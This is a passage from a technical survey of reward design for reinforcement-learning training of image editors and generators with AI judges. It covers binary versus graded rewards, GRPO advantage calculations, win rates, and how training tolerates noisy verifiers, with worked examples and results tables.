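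$$\mu^{\dagger} - \tau = D(\mu - \tau), \qquad \Sigma^{\dagger} = D\,\Sigma\,D,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing a positive stretch factor for each criterion. For any criterion with three or more grades, that factor has to be 1. One cutoff supplies one equation, which can't determine both the mean and the spread of the scores. Two cutoffs supply two equations, which determine both. A fourth grade therefore adds nothing against this kind of change, while a single yes-or-no criterion in a graded checklist brings the problem back for that criterion.

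The theorem covers strict marks such as those in RubricRL, but not the yes-probability. If the yes-probability rises with the hidden score, stretching that score will change the probability.

### The theorem in experiments

Cole trained a small language model with GRPO on maths problems (MATH), university science problems (SciBench) and medical questions (HealthBench). A fixed judge marked each maths and science answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of seven criteria. Between 16% and 17% of these marks were 0.5.

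Cole estimated the hidden scores and cutoffs from 8,192 early answers in each subject, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. In all 14 cases, the pass-or-fail verdicts had exactly the same distribution as before, as the theorem requires. With three grades, the stretch changed the distribution by between 0.02 and 0.11 in total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. (In the example with the edits, the difference is 0.15.) Given 1,024 answers, a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect each of the 14 stretches at least 96.5% of the time.

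Both distributions were known exactly in that test, whereas a developer would have to estimate them. Cole also created the stretches artificially, so the experiment doesn't show that training produces them. Nobody checked the judge's grades against people's. The paper doesn't compare a policy trained on two grades with one trained on three, so its result about what verdicts can reveal doesn't show that graded rewards train better models.

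The failure on HealthBench concerns a different part of the theory, the assumption that a policy which really improves does so on all criteria together, through one shared factor of quality. Cole uses this assumption to separate suspicious changes from real progress. Predictions based on it were reasonably accurate for changes in verdicts in maths and science. For the medical questions they were worse than assuming no change at all, possibly because the tasks were so varied that each criterion moved separately. Image editing may have the same problem, since a model that learns to make bolder changes may follow instructions better but preserve less of the photograph.

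Even a very fine scale cannot reveal some changes. If training raises the score on every criterion in proportion to its dependence on the shared factor, the scores look the same as they would after real improvement. Answers that merely sound more competent could have this effect. Cole constructed two policies with the same distribution over all 2,187 combinations of seven grades, although their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Four searches through real answers found no natural example. Detecting such a change requires evidence from outside the judge, such as correct answers or human checks.

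Any scale with a limited number of grades also hides changes in quality within a grade. In the example above, an edit can rise from 4.5 to 6.5 and still count as partially satisfied. Adding grades makes each one narrower but creates more cutoffs, which have to stay fixed for the comparison to work. In Cole's experiments, the cutoffs already appeared to drift during training.

### Judges of pictures

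No published study seems to have asked judges of image edits the same question with two, three and more grades while keeping everything else equal. *UniWorld-V2* compared a yes-or-no question with a 0-to-5 scale, but the two prompts also defined success differently. Luo and colleagues compared only 0–10 and 0–30 scales for EditScore. *LH-Bench* (2026) has a judge score educational videos on both a 3-point and a 5-point scale, but also has no yes-or-no version.

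Designers of image benchmarks have mostly chosen a scale by reasoning about the task. *I2I-Bench* (2025), an image-editing benchmark, uses yes or no for whether a requested change happened, and five levels for qualities such as how naturally an added object blends in. The reasoning is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test it by asking the same question both ways. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), a judge matched people on 91% of images when deciding whether an unwanted object was absent, and its 1-to-5 ratings of quality and fidelity to the prompt correlated with theirs at 0.71 or higher. These figures can't settle the matter either, because they come from different questions and measure agreement differently.

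The most useful visual evidence comes from *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. People compared pairs of rebuilt figures, and the researchers checked how often the figure people preferred also had the higher score from the judge. When the two scores were less than two points apart, the preferred figure had the higher score in 46.7% of comparisons, which is close to chance. The share rose to 58.2% for differences of two to five points, 70.2% for five to ten, and 87.0% for more than ten. Two people who compared the same pair agreed in only 59.1% of cases.

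The judge's scores therefore carried much information about large differences in quality and almost none about small ones. *ReFigBench* treats any difference of less than two points as a tie. GRPO has no such rule, so it can magnify small differences in score.

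## What training does with each kind of reward

GRPO compares each output with the others in its group, so the same verdict can have a large effect in one group and none in another. If a strict yes-or-no reward gives every output in a group the same verdict, the policy learns nothing from that group. Graded scores can make the policy learn as much from trivial differences between outputs as from real ones.

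### Passes and failures in a group of eight

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts to paint the car red and the judge passes six of them. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean reward is 0.75. The population standard deviation, which averages the squared deviations over all eight outputs, is 0.433. Each pass therefore gets an advantage of 0.25/0.433 = +0.58, and each failure gets −0.75/0.433 = −1.73. If $p$ is the share of outputs that pass, the general formulas are

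$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare verdicts have the greatest effect. Early in training, when few edits pass, a single success gets more than two and a half times the advantage it would get in an evenly split group. Later, when most edits pass, the occasional failure gets the large value instead. (Some software divides by one less than the number of outputs when it calculates the standard deviation. Feng and colleagues do this, which makes every advantage 13% smaller in the groups of four that they train on.)

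If all eight edits pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the time spent generating and judging the pictures is wasted. The next table shows how often this would happen if every attempt had the same chance of passing.

| Chance of passing | Uniform groups of 8 | Uniform groups of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 75% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 43% | 8% |
| 95% | 66% | 29% |
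| 99% | 92% | 79% |

Real instructions vary in difficulty, so for the same average pass rate, more groups contain only outputs with the same reward. A strict reward therefore provides less training signal as the policy improves. Larger groups delay the problem, but a group of 24 requires generating and judging three times as many outputs as a group of eight. A checklist also delays it, because outputs get the same reward only if they meet the same number of criteria.

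### Grades that hardly differ

The expected scores in a group are almost never all equal, so nearly every group produces nonzero advantages. Suppose four good edits earn 0.96, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.98. The mean is 0.97 and the standard deviation is 0.0071, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. A group with rewards of 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80 gets the same advantages, although its worst edit is a failure and its best is good.

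The squares of the advantages in a group always add up to the number of outputs, unless all the rewards are equal. Every group therefore has the same total weight in training, however small the differences between its rewards, and a group of near-ties gets an update of ordinary size when it should get a small one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the result an *illusory advantage*. They argue that tightly clustered scores produce oversized updates because the size of the update is proportional to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. However, the deviations from the mean shrink along with $\sigma$ in a tight cluster, so the two effects cancel out.

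With DiffusionNFT, the outcome depends on the scaling factor $Z$. Zheng and colleagues suggested using the standard deviation across all instructions, which doesn't shrink when one group's rewards are close together. Feng and colleagues instead divide by the group's standard deviation and then by 5. The table shows what the best and worst edits in the two groups would get under each method.

| Rewards in the group | GRPO | DiffusionNFT, $Z$ = 0.10 for all groups | DiffusionNFT, scaled by group |
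|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 | +1.41 and −1.41 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.64 and 0.36 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80 | +1.41 and −1.41 | 1 and 0 | 0.64 and 0.36 |

A value of 0.5 has no effect on the policy, so with a common $Z$, the near-ties have only a tenth of the effect of the real differences. Scaling by group gives the two groups equal weight, as GRPO does. Dividing by 5 makes the updates smaller for both groups.

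### Discarding uninformative groups

For strict verdicts, the usual remedy is to replace uniform groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO developed for language models, discards any prompt whose outputs are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling others, so training uses only prompts of moderate difficulty. Discarding a uniform group doesn't change the direction of an update, because all its advantages are zero, but replacing it gives the policy more to learn from in each batch.

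DAPO's rule didn't help in RubricRL, the checklist method of Feng and colleagues. Their image generator scored 83.3% on GenEval with the rule and 83.5% without it. A likely reason is that averaging ten marks rarely produces the groups the rule is meant to remove. For a group to count as entirely correct, every picture in it would have to meet all ten criteria.

They also tried generating extra pictures and choosing four with widely spread rewards. They started with the picture whose reward was closest to the median, then kept adding the one whose reward was furthest from those already chosen. This again gave 83.5%, so greater spread evidently didn't help by itself. Their own rule, which chooses a mix of top-scoring and random pictures, reached 84.7%.

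When pictures are chosen this way, the mean and standard deviation can come from the whole group or from only the chosen pictures. Suppose 16 pictures have a mean reward of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the four chosen ones have rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50. Using the statistics for all 16, the advantages of the four are +1.5, +1.5, 0 and −0.5, so training mostly reinforces. If the statistics come from the four alone, the advantages are +0.98, +0.98, −0.70 and −1.26, which restores the balance between reinforcement and discouragement. Feng and colleagues got 83.4% using the whole group and 84.7% using only the chosen pictures.

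For graded scores, the groups to discard are those with small differences rather than none. The filter in *UniWorld-V2* has two thresholds, $\tau_\mu$ for the mean reward and $\tau_\sigma$ for the variance. A group has no influence on the update if

$$\text{mean}(r) > \tau_\mu \quad \text{and} \quad \text{var}(r) < \tau_\sigma.$$

The filter drops a group only when both conditions hold, so it keeps groups in which every edit is almost equally bad. Rewards of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04 still produce advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Small differences between the judge's scores are no more reliable at the bottom of the scale than at the top, though keeping such groups may still be justified because the policy has the most to learn from instructions it can't yet follow.

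Adding the filter raised Qwen-Image-Edit's score on GEdit-Bench from 7.74 to 7.76 out of 10. The paper's text gives the score before filtering as 7.72, so the gain was either 0.02 or 0.04. Switching to a larger judge had added 0.08. The filter takes little extra compute, since the judge has already scored the edits, but the gain is too small to show that near-ties were doing much harm here. They may do more harm with a weaker judge. The variance of the rewards collapsed early in training with judges of 3 and 7 billion parameters but stayed high with one of 32 billion.

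### Subtracting the mean without dividing

A designer can also leave out the division and use each reward minus the group's mean as its advantage. The near-ties then get −0.01, 0, 0 and +0.01, while the group with real differences gets −0.30, 0, 0 and +0.30. This needs no thresholds, because a group's weight falls gradually as its rewards move closer together.

Removing the division by the standard deviation has a milder effect on strict verdicts. With six passes out of eight, each pass gets +0.25 and each failure −0.75, so a failure still counts three times as much as a pass. With only one pass, the pass gets +0.875 and each failure −0.125. Lopsided groups lose some influence relative to evenly split ones. The sizes of the eight advantages in a group with one pass add up to 66% of the total for an evenly split group when GRPO divides, and 44% when it doesn't. If all eight samples pass or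 all fail, every advantage is still zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

The drawback is that the scale of the rewards now matters. Some judges score certain tasks within a narrow range. If object removals score between 0.60 and 0.70 and background changes score between 0.20 and 0.90, the policy will learn mainly about backgrounds, even if the judge ranks both kinds of edit equally well. Dividing by one standard deviation for all instructions has the same drawback, because it changes only the overall size of the updates.

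Wang and colleagues object that weaker updates don't solve the problem. If the judge consistently gives slightly higher scores for something irrelevant, the policy will still move toward it, only more slowly. They propose replacing the scores altogether.

### Win rates

In Pref-GRPO, the judge sees two pictures generated from the same prompt and decides which is better. The software repeats this for every pair in the group. The reward of picture $i$ is its *win rate*, the share of the other pictures that it beats:

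$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the judge prefers picture $i$ to picture $j$ and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight, a picture that beats five others gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. GRPO then calculates the advantages from the win rates in the usual way. Each comparison has only two possible outcomes, but the reward can take eight values. In this respect a win rate resembles a checklist reward, with the other pictures in place of the criteria.

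The next table compares win rates with scores for a group of one bad picture and three good ones, assuming the judge's choices follow the scores.

| Score | Advantage from the score | Win rate | Advantage from the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | +0.61 | 1 | +1.34 |
| 0.97 | +0.58 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| 0.96 | +0.55 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 0.20 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

Scores produce more sensible advantages here because they separate the failure from three near-equal successes. Win rates depend only on rank, so training on them makes the policy less likely to produce the picture that scored 0.96. With win rates, any group of four with a clear order gets the same advantages, whether its scores range from 0.20 to 0.98 or from 0.95 to 0.98.

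Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they spread the rewards over the whole range from 0 to 1. That can't be the full explanation, since GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which cancels a wider spread. Win rates will do better than scores when the judge is more reliable at comparing two similar pictures than at grading each one alone. But its comparisons may be inconsistent. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the three pictures have equal win rates, and in a group of three the policy would learn nothing. Scores can't produce such a cycle, so they always give some ranking despite small errors.

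The method needs many more calls to the judge because a group of $G$ pictures has $G(G-1)/2$ pairs to compare, which is 28 for eight pictures and 120 for sixteen. Wang and colleagues measured this overhead using training steps of four groups each, with the judge running on four dedicated GPUs.

| Pictures per group | Judge calls for scores | Time | Judge calls for win rates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
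| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 12 | – | – | 264 | 14 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

The time grows more slowly than the number of calls because the judge handles many calls at once. For sixteen pictures, win rates need fewer calls than the 160 RubricRL needs to check ten criteria per picture. Going by the figures, though, the judge sees each pair only once. Asking about every pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, would double the calls.

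To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with groups of eight pictures. They measured the results on GenEval and on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer yes-or-no questions about each picture. One version trained on scores from UnifiedReward, and another converted those scores to win rates first. The full method used UnifiedReward-Think, which compares two pictures directly.

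| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| The same scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 |

The full method beat training on the scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench. Converting the scores to win rates accounts for only 0.70 points of that gain, and the other 5.14 came with the change of judge. On GenEval, the conversion accounts for about a quarter of the gain. Wang and colleagues conclude that the switch to relative preferences is the key factor, and support this with pictures in which the conversion alone reduced a drift towards dark images. Their benchmark results suggest that the better judge mattered more than the conversion. They report one result for each version, without a range from repeated runs, so the 0.70-point gain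 could be due to chance.

Win rates did do better in another of their comparisons. The average UnifiedReward score of the generator's pictures rose from 3.04 to 3.14 when they trained it directly on that score, and to 3.20 when they trained it on win rates derived from the score. The generator therefore did better on the judge's own measure when training ignored the size of the differences between scores.

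### When the policy is itself a judge

The clearest results in favour of continuous rewards come from experiments in which the policy is a judge that learns to grade pictures as people do. Ma, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Eval-R1*, used GRPO to train a multimodal language model on 36,000 examples, each with a reference score from 0 to 10. The model writes out its reasoning and then a score, and the reward depends on how far that score is from the reference:

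$$R = 1 - 2\,\frac{|s_{\text{pred}} - s_{\text{ref}}|}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

If the reference is 7, a continuous reward gives 1 for a prediction of 7, 0.8 for an 8 and 0.2 for a 3. A binary reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Suppose the model samples four answers to the same question and predicts 3, 5, 8 and 9. None is correct, so all four binary rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from them. The continuous rewards are 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, which give advantages of −1.61, +0.23, +1.15 and +0.23. Training then favours the 8 over the 3, even though both are wrong.

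The next table shows how well the trained judges agreed with people. The first two rows give rank correlations, multiplied by 100, and the third gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the picture people preferred.

| Test | Binary reward | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (T2I-Eval) | 47.3 | 58.1 |
| Faithfulness to the prompt (TIFA v1.0) | 61.0 | 69.0 |
| Choice between two pictures (ImageReward) | 65.2 | 66.1 |

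(For the first test, the paper's comparison lists the continuous version at 58.74, but its other results show that this figure belongs to a version with extra training. The matching version scored 58.13, which leaves a gap of almost 11 points.)

The advantage nearly disappeared when the judge had to choose between two pictures. Ma, Lan and colleagues suggest this is because there are only three possible answers (the first picture, the second or a tie). A model guessing among three answers will often be right by chance, so fewer groups have no correct answer. The large gaps in the other two tests therefore seem to come partly from how rarely the model gives the exact score.

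Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *REVEALER*, also train a judge with a continuous reward, but their human labels are mostly a matter of yes or no. For each element of a prompt, such as an object or its colour, the judge marks the relevant area of the picture, explains its reasoning and gives a score $\hat{s}$ from 0 to 1. The reward for $N$ elements is

$$r = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2,$$

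where $s_i$ is the reference score. Shi and colleagues chose squares to penalise large errors more heavily. For yes-or-no labels, the squares have a further benefit. Suppose people would answer "yes" in a share $q$ of cases like the one in front of the judge. A score of $s$ then has an expected penalty of

$$q(1-s)^2 + (1-q)s^2,$$

which is smallest when $s = q$. With $q = 0.7$, a score of 0.7 costs 0.21 on average, while a confident 1 costs 0.30. The judge earns most by giving its honest estimate of the probability. A reward based on the plain distance, like the one in *T2I-Eval-R1*, would make 1 the best answer, since it would cost 0.30 on average and 0.7 would cost 0.42. A judge trained on squared errors can therefore learn to give meaningful intermediate scores from labels that contain none.

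Neither experiment shows that graded rewards are better for image generators or editors. When the model being trained is a judge, the software calculates the reward from a human label, so if the label is 7, a prediction of 8 really is more accurate than a prediction of 3. But nobody has labelled the new pictures that a generator or editor makes, so the grade is another model's estimate. A difference between 0.6 and 0.7 may then reflect a better picture or an error by the judge. A continuous reward includes both real differences in quality and the judge's errors, while a strict yes-or-no reward removes some of each.

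Some binary rewards are also harder to earn than others. A judge that has to match a human score earns the reward with only one of its many possible answers, whereas an editor can satisfy "Is the bodywork red?" with many different pictures. A strict reward therefore leaves far fewer groups without any success when training the editor than when training the judge.

### Strict and continuous marks for a generator

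In RubricRL, Feng and colleagues trained their Phi3 image generator with strict marks of 1 or 0 for each criterion, and again with continuous marks, keeping the other settings the same. The overall GenEval scores were 84.68% with strict marks and 81.70% with continuous ones.

| GenEval category | Strict marks | Continuous marks |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Two objects | 93.4% | 92.7% |
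| Position | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| Two objects, each with its own colour | 76.5% | 67.3% |
| Counting and colour of a single object (average of the two) | 77.7% | 74.4% |
| Overall | 84.7% | 81.7% |

The overall score is the average of six categories, and the combined row for counting and single colours is calculated from the other figures. About half of the total gap comes from prompts that give each of two objects its own colour, and most of the rest comes from the combined row. Feng and colleagues report that strict marks worked better where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in counting, and that finer marks can help with colour by rewarding small improvements. If the generator trained on continuous marks matched or beat the strict version's 94.2% on single colours, it scored at most 54.7% on counting, compared with 61.3% for the strict version.

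Partial credit might hurt counting. Suppose a prompt asks for three cups, and four pictures show three, four, four and five. Strict marks of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1.73 to the correct picture and −0.58 to each of the others. Continuous marks of 1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 give +1.54, −0.14, −0.14 and −1.26. The continuous marks therefore penalize four cups only slightly, although four is as wrong as five for anyone who needs three.

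GenEval also counts each picture as right or wrong, so it resembles the strict reward more closely than the graded one. Part of the strict reward's lead may come from that resemblance. A test that gave credit for near misses might have produced a smaller gap.

The comparison gives one score for each version, without error bars, but other results in the same paper indicate how much scores vary. Feng and colleagues used strict marks to train seven versions that differed only in how many pictures they generated for each prompt and how many they kept. The scores ranged from 82.9% to 84.7%, with no clear trend. All seven were above the 81.7% for continuous marks, so the lead for strict marks is probably not due to one lucky run. But the strict version in the comparison was the best of the seven, and using their average of 83.6% instead reduces the lead from 3.0 points to 1.9.

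For the category with two coloured objects, the paper's scores mostly move in steps of a quarter of a percentage point, which fits a test of 400 pictures. If so, the strict version got 306 right and the continuous version 269. The 95% margin of error for this difference is about six points, so chance variation in the test pictures would not easily explain the nine-point gap. The margin would be wider if several pictures came from each prompt, and it doesn't include differences between training runs.

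*AlphaGRPO* found the opposite, with yes-probabilities scoring about one point higher than strict marks. The two results may be compatible, because a yes-probability only adds the judge's doubt to a yes-or-no answer, whereas a partial mark requires the judge to decide how much credit a near miss deserves. This explanation fits the poor results of the printed score in the comparison by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, but it is tentative because the experiments used different judges and generators.

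### Evidence from editors

The experiments with image editors don't settle whether yes-or-no or graded rewards work better. *UniWorld-V2* trained its editors on only one kind of reward. In *Visual Jev Rewards*, a checklist and direct grades produced almost equally good editors, but the two rewards came from judges of very different sizes. The checklist reward also averaged the judge's probabilities of answering "yes", so neither reward was a strict yes or no.

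## How much random error training tolerates

A judge that makes mistakes can still be used to train a good model, as long as it scores good outputs higher than bad ones on average. The effect of random mistakes is easiest to calculate for a yes-or-no judge, which can only err by accepting a bad output or rejecting a good one.

### Two error rates

Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs that the judge passes, and $b$ the false-negative rate, the share of good outputs that it fails. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a good output earns $1-b$ on average and a bad one earns $a$. The difference is

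$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b.$$

A perfect judge would make the difference 1, so errors multiply it by $J$, which statisticians call Youden's index. If $J$ is 0, the judge passes good and bad outputs equally often, as a coin toss would. If $J$ is negative, it passes bad outputs more often than good ones.

Suppose the judge passes 30% of bad car edits and fails 10% of good ones, so that $J = 0.6$. In a large group where half the edits are good, it passes 60%, and the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.49$. The expected advantages are

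$$A_{\text{good}} = \frac{0.9-0.6}{0.49} = +0.61, \qquad A_{\text{bad}} = \frac{0.3-0.6}{0.49} = -0.61,$$

where a perfect judge would give +1 and −1. GRPO keeps the total size of the advantages the same, so the errors don't make the updates smaller. They replace part of the signal with random pushes. The square of 0.61 is about 0.37, which means that only 37% of the squared advantages reflects quality. The random pushes tend to cancel out over many groups, while the signal adds up.

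The loss also depends on how many outputs are good, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The table shows the gap between the expected advantages of good and bad outputs in large groups.

| Good outputs | Gap with a perfect judge | Gap with the judge above | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.25 | 38% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.22 | 61% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.64 | 49% |
| 99% | 10.05 | 1.95 | 19% |

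When 99% of the edits are good, 93% of the edits this judge fails are also good, so the few real failures are hard to distinguish from the good edits it fails by mistake. Without the division, exactly 60% of the gap would remain in every row.

### Slower learning or reversed learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether errors only slow learning down or can also reverse it. In the simplest version of their model, the share $p$ of bad outputs changes over time as

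$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts. Only $J$ can change the sign. If it is positive, bad outputs die out, however slowly. If it is negative, they take over.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training with $J = 0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps as training without errors, but their analysis implies a larger slowdown late in training. Without false negatives, the share of bad outputs eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, so cutting it to a hundredth takes ten times as many steps. Any false negatives slow the eventual decline to $1/t$, so the same cut takes a hundred times as many steps.

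The experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, and the model wrote programs in groups of eight. Unit tests ran each program and checked its results, and the software then flipped some of the pass-or-fail verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems. The results are averages of five runs.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
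|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning follows the sign of $J$, as predicted. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is surprisingly steep for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that the real $J$ may have been lower because programs cut off for excessive length received zero reward.

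The claim that errors leave the final result unchanged has less support. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after two passes through the problems, so a developer with a fixed budget would get a worse model. The theory also assumes no penalty for moving away from the reference model. With that penalty, learning stops where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller $J$ leaves more bad outputs at that point.

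False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$, perhaps partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the model has a 12.8% chance of solving each problem, the judge with 70% false negatives passes 4% of programs, while the one with 70% false positives passes 74%. In large groups, the gap between the expected advantages of correct and incorrect programs would be 1.56 with the first judge and 0.68 with the second. In groups of eight, the gaps would be about 0.75 and 0.60, because the first judge passes nothing in most groups, which makes every advantage in those groups zero.

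### Errors that affect a whole group

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others. The reward was the share of three unit tests that the program passed, or −0.25 if the answer had no proper code block.

One experiment varied both error rates. For each group of 16 programs, one random draw determined whether every pass became a failure, and a separate draw determined whether every failure became a pass. The table gives the best score each run reached on the test problems. The model scored 0.487 before training, and runs without added errors reached 0.900 on average.

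| False-positive rate | False negatives 5% | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.896 |
| 15% | 0.906 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.901 | 0.860 |
| 30% | 0.905 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.895 | 0.888 |
| 40% | 0.887 | 0.896 | 0.875 | 0.851 | 0.843 |
| 50% | 0.878 | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.823 | 0.781 |

Every setting used the same single random seed, and picking the best score of each run inflates the results. The design also can't show which kind of error is worse, because swapping the two error rates changes nothing. If the software makes both changes to a group, all its advantages reverse. If it makes only one, every program gets the same score and the advantages are zero. The average advantage is $J$ times the correct one, whichever rate is higher. Scores for pairs of settings with swapped rates therefore differ only by chance. They differ by up to 0.026,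 so smaller differences in the table mean little.

The score still rose from 0.487 to 0.781 in the bottom right corner, where $J$ is 0, because the software never altered the penalty for a missing code block. Any answer with proper code still earned more than one without it, and in half the groups this was the only difference left. The untrained model often ran out of space before finishing its answer, so it could improve a lot by learning to finish. Plesner and colleagues can't say how much of the gain came from formatting and how much from better programming.

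Their other experiment has three to six seeds per setting. Here, a single random decision reverses all the test results in a group.

| Groups reversed | $J$ | Best score | Score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.891 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.893 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 | 0.355 |

Reversing a fifth of the groups lowered the score by less than one point on average late in training, although the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. With half the groups reversed, the score peaked and then declined, which the best score alone does not show.

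Training tolerates these errors largely because they affect whole groups. A reversed group pushes the policy in the wrong direction, but the correct groups outweigh it. If every program in a group is right, reversing the results leaves all the scores equal and does no harm. Independent errors, however, create score differences between equally correct programs. A judge that wrongly fails each program 10% of the time will fail at least one program in 81% of groups of 16 correct programs. If it fails only one, that program gets an advantage of −3.87.

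The results fit this explanation. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual programs 10% of the time, the best score was 0.864, and reversing individual tests gave 0.854. Both are lower than the 0.893 for reversing 20% of whole groups, though they come from only two runs each. A judge that looks at one edit at a time probably makes both individual and group errors, since it may misread a single picture or misunderstand the instruction and misjudge the whole group.

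### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows both error rates, simple arithmetic can undo their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace the judge's verdict $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}.$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.30 and a false-negative rate of 0.10, the corrected reward is 1.17 for a pass and −0.50 for a failure. A good edit then earns an average of $0.9(1.17) - 0.1(0.50) = 1$ and a bad one $0.3(1.17) - 0.7(0.50) = 0$, the same as with a perfect judge.

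Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected value directly in place of the advantage. The correction divides by $J$, so it magnifies random variation when $J$ is small.

Their alternative, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, $b$. A pass gets the weight $b$ and a failure gets $b-1$, or +0.10 and −0.90 in the example. Good edits then average 0 and bad ones −0.60, so on average training pushes the policy away from bad edits and neither toward nor away from good ones.

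Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate for maths answers by having a small language model recheck a sample of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and counting how many it accepted. For each of four models, the forward correction with this estimate beat the uncorrected rule-based reward by 1.4 to 2.4 points on average across six benchmarks. Using a language model's verdicts as the reward did worse than the rule-based reward for all four.

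A correction only changes the weights of passes and failures, without identifying which verdicts were wrong. GRPO's weights depend on how many outputs in the group pass, while the corrected weights are fixed, so part of the gain may come from dropping the group comparison rather than from knowing the error rates.

### Where the evidence agrees

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, most of them about mathematics. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, and lower the final result when the budget is fixed. They also report that realistic judges can have similar values of $J$ while erring mostly in opposite directions. One language model that checked maths answers had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives ($J$ = 0.50), while a reward model had 2.0% false positives and 39.2% false negatives ($J$ = 0.59).

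However, $J$ doesn't fully predict the outcome. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the maths benchmark MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4.

Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. One Qwen maths model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Researchers disagree about the reason, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Whatever the reason, a Qwen model's progress under a noisy judge is weak evidence that it learned from the judge's verdicts.

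### Errors in graded scores

A graded score can be wrong by any amount. Suppose the judge gives output $i$ the score

$$s_i = q_i + c + e_i,$$

where $q_i$ is its real quality, $c$ is an error common to the whole group, and $e_i$ is an independent error. Subtracting the group's mean removes $c$, unless some scores hit the end of the scale.

A yes-or-no verdict lacks this protection. With a pass mark of 0.60, edits with a quality of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 should get verdicts of 0, 1, 1 and 1. If the judge scores every edit 0.20 too low, the verdicts become 0, 0, 0 and 1.

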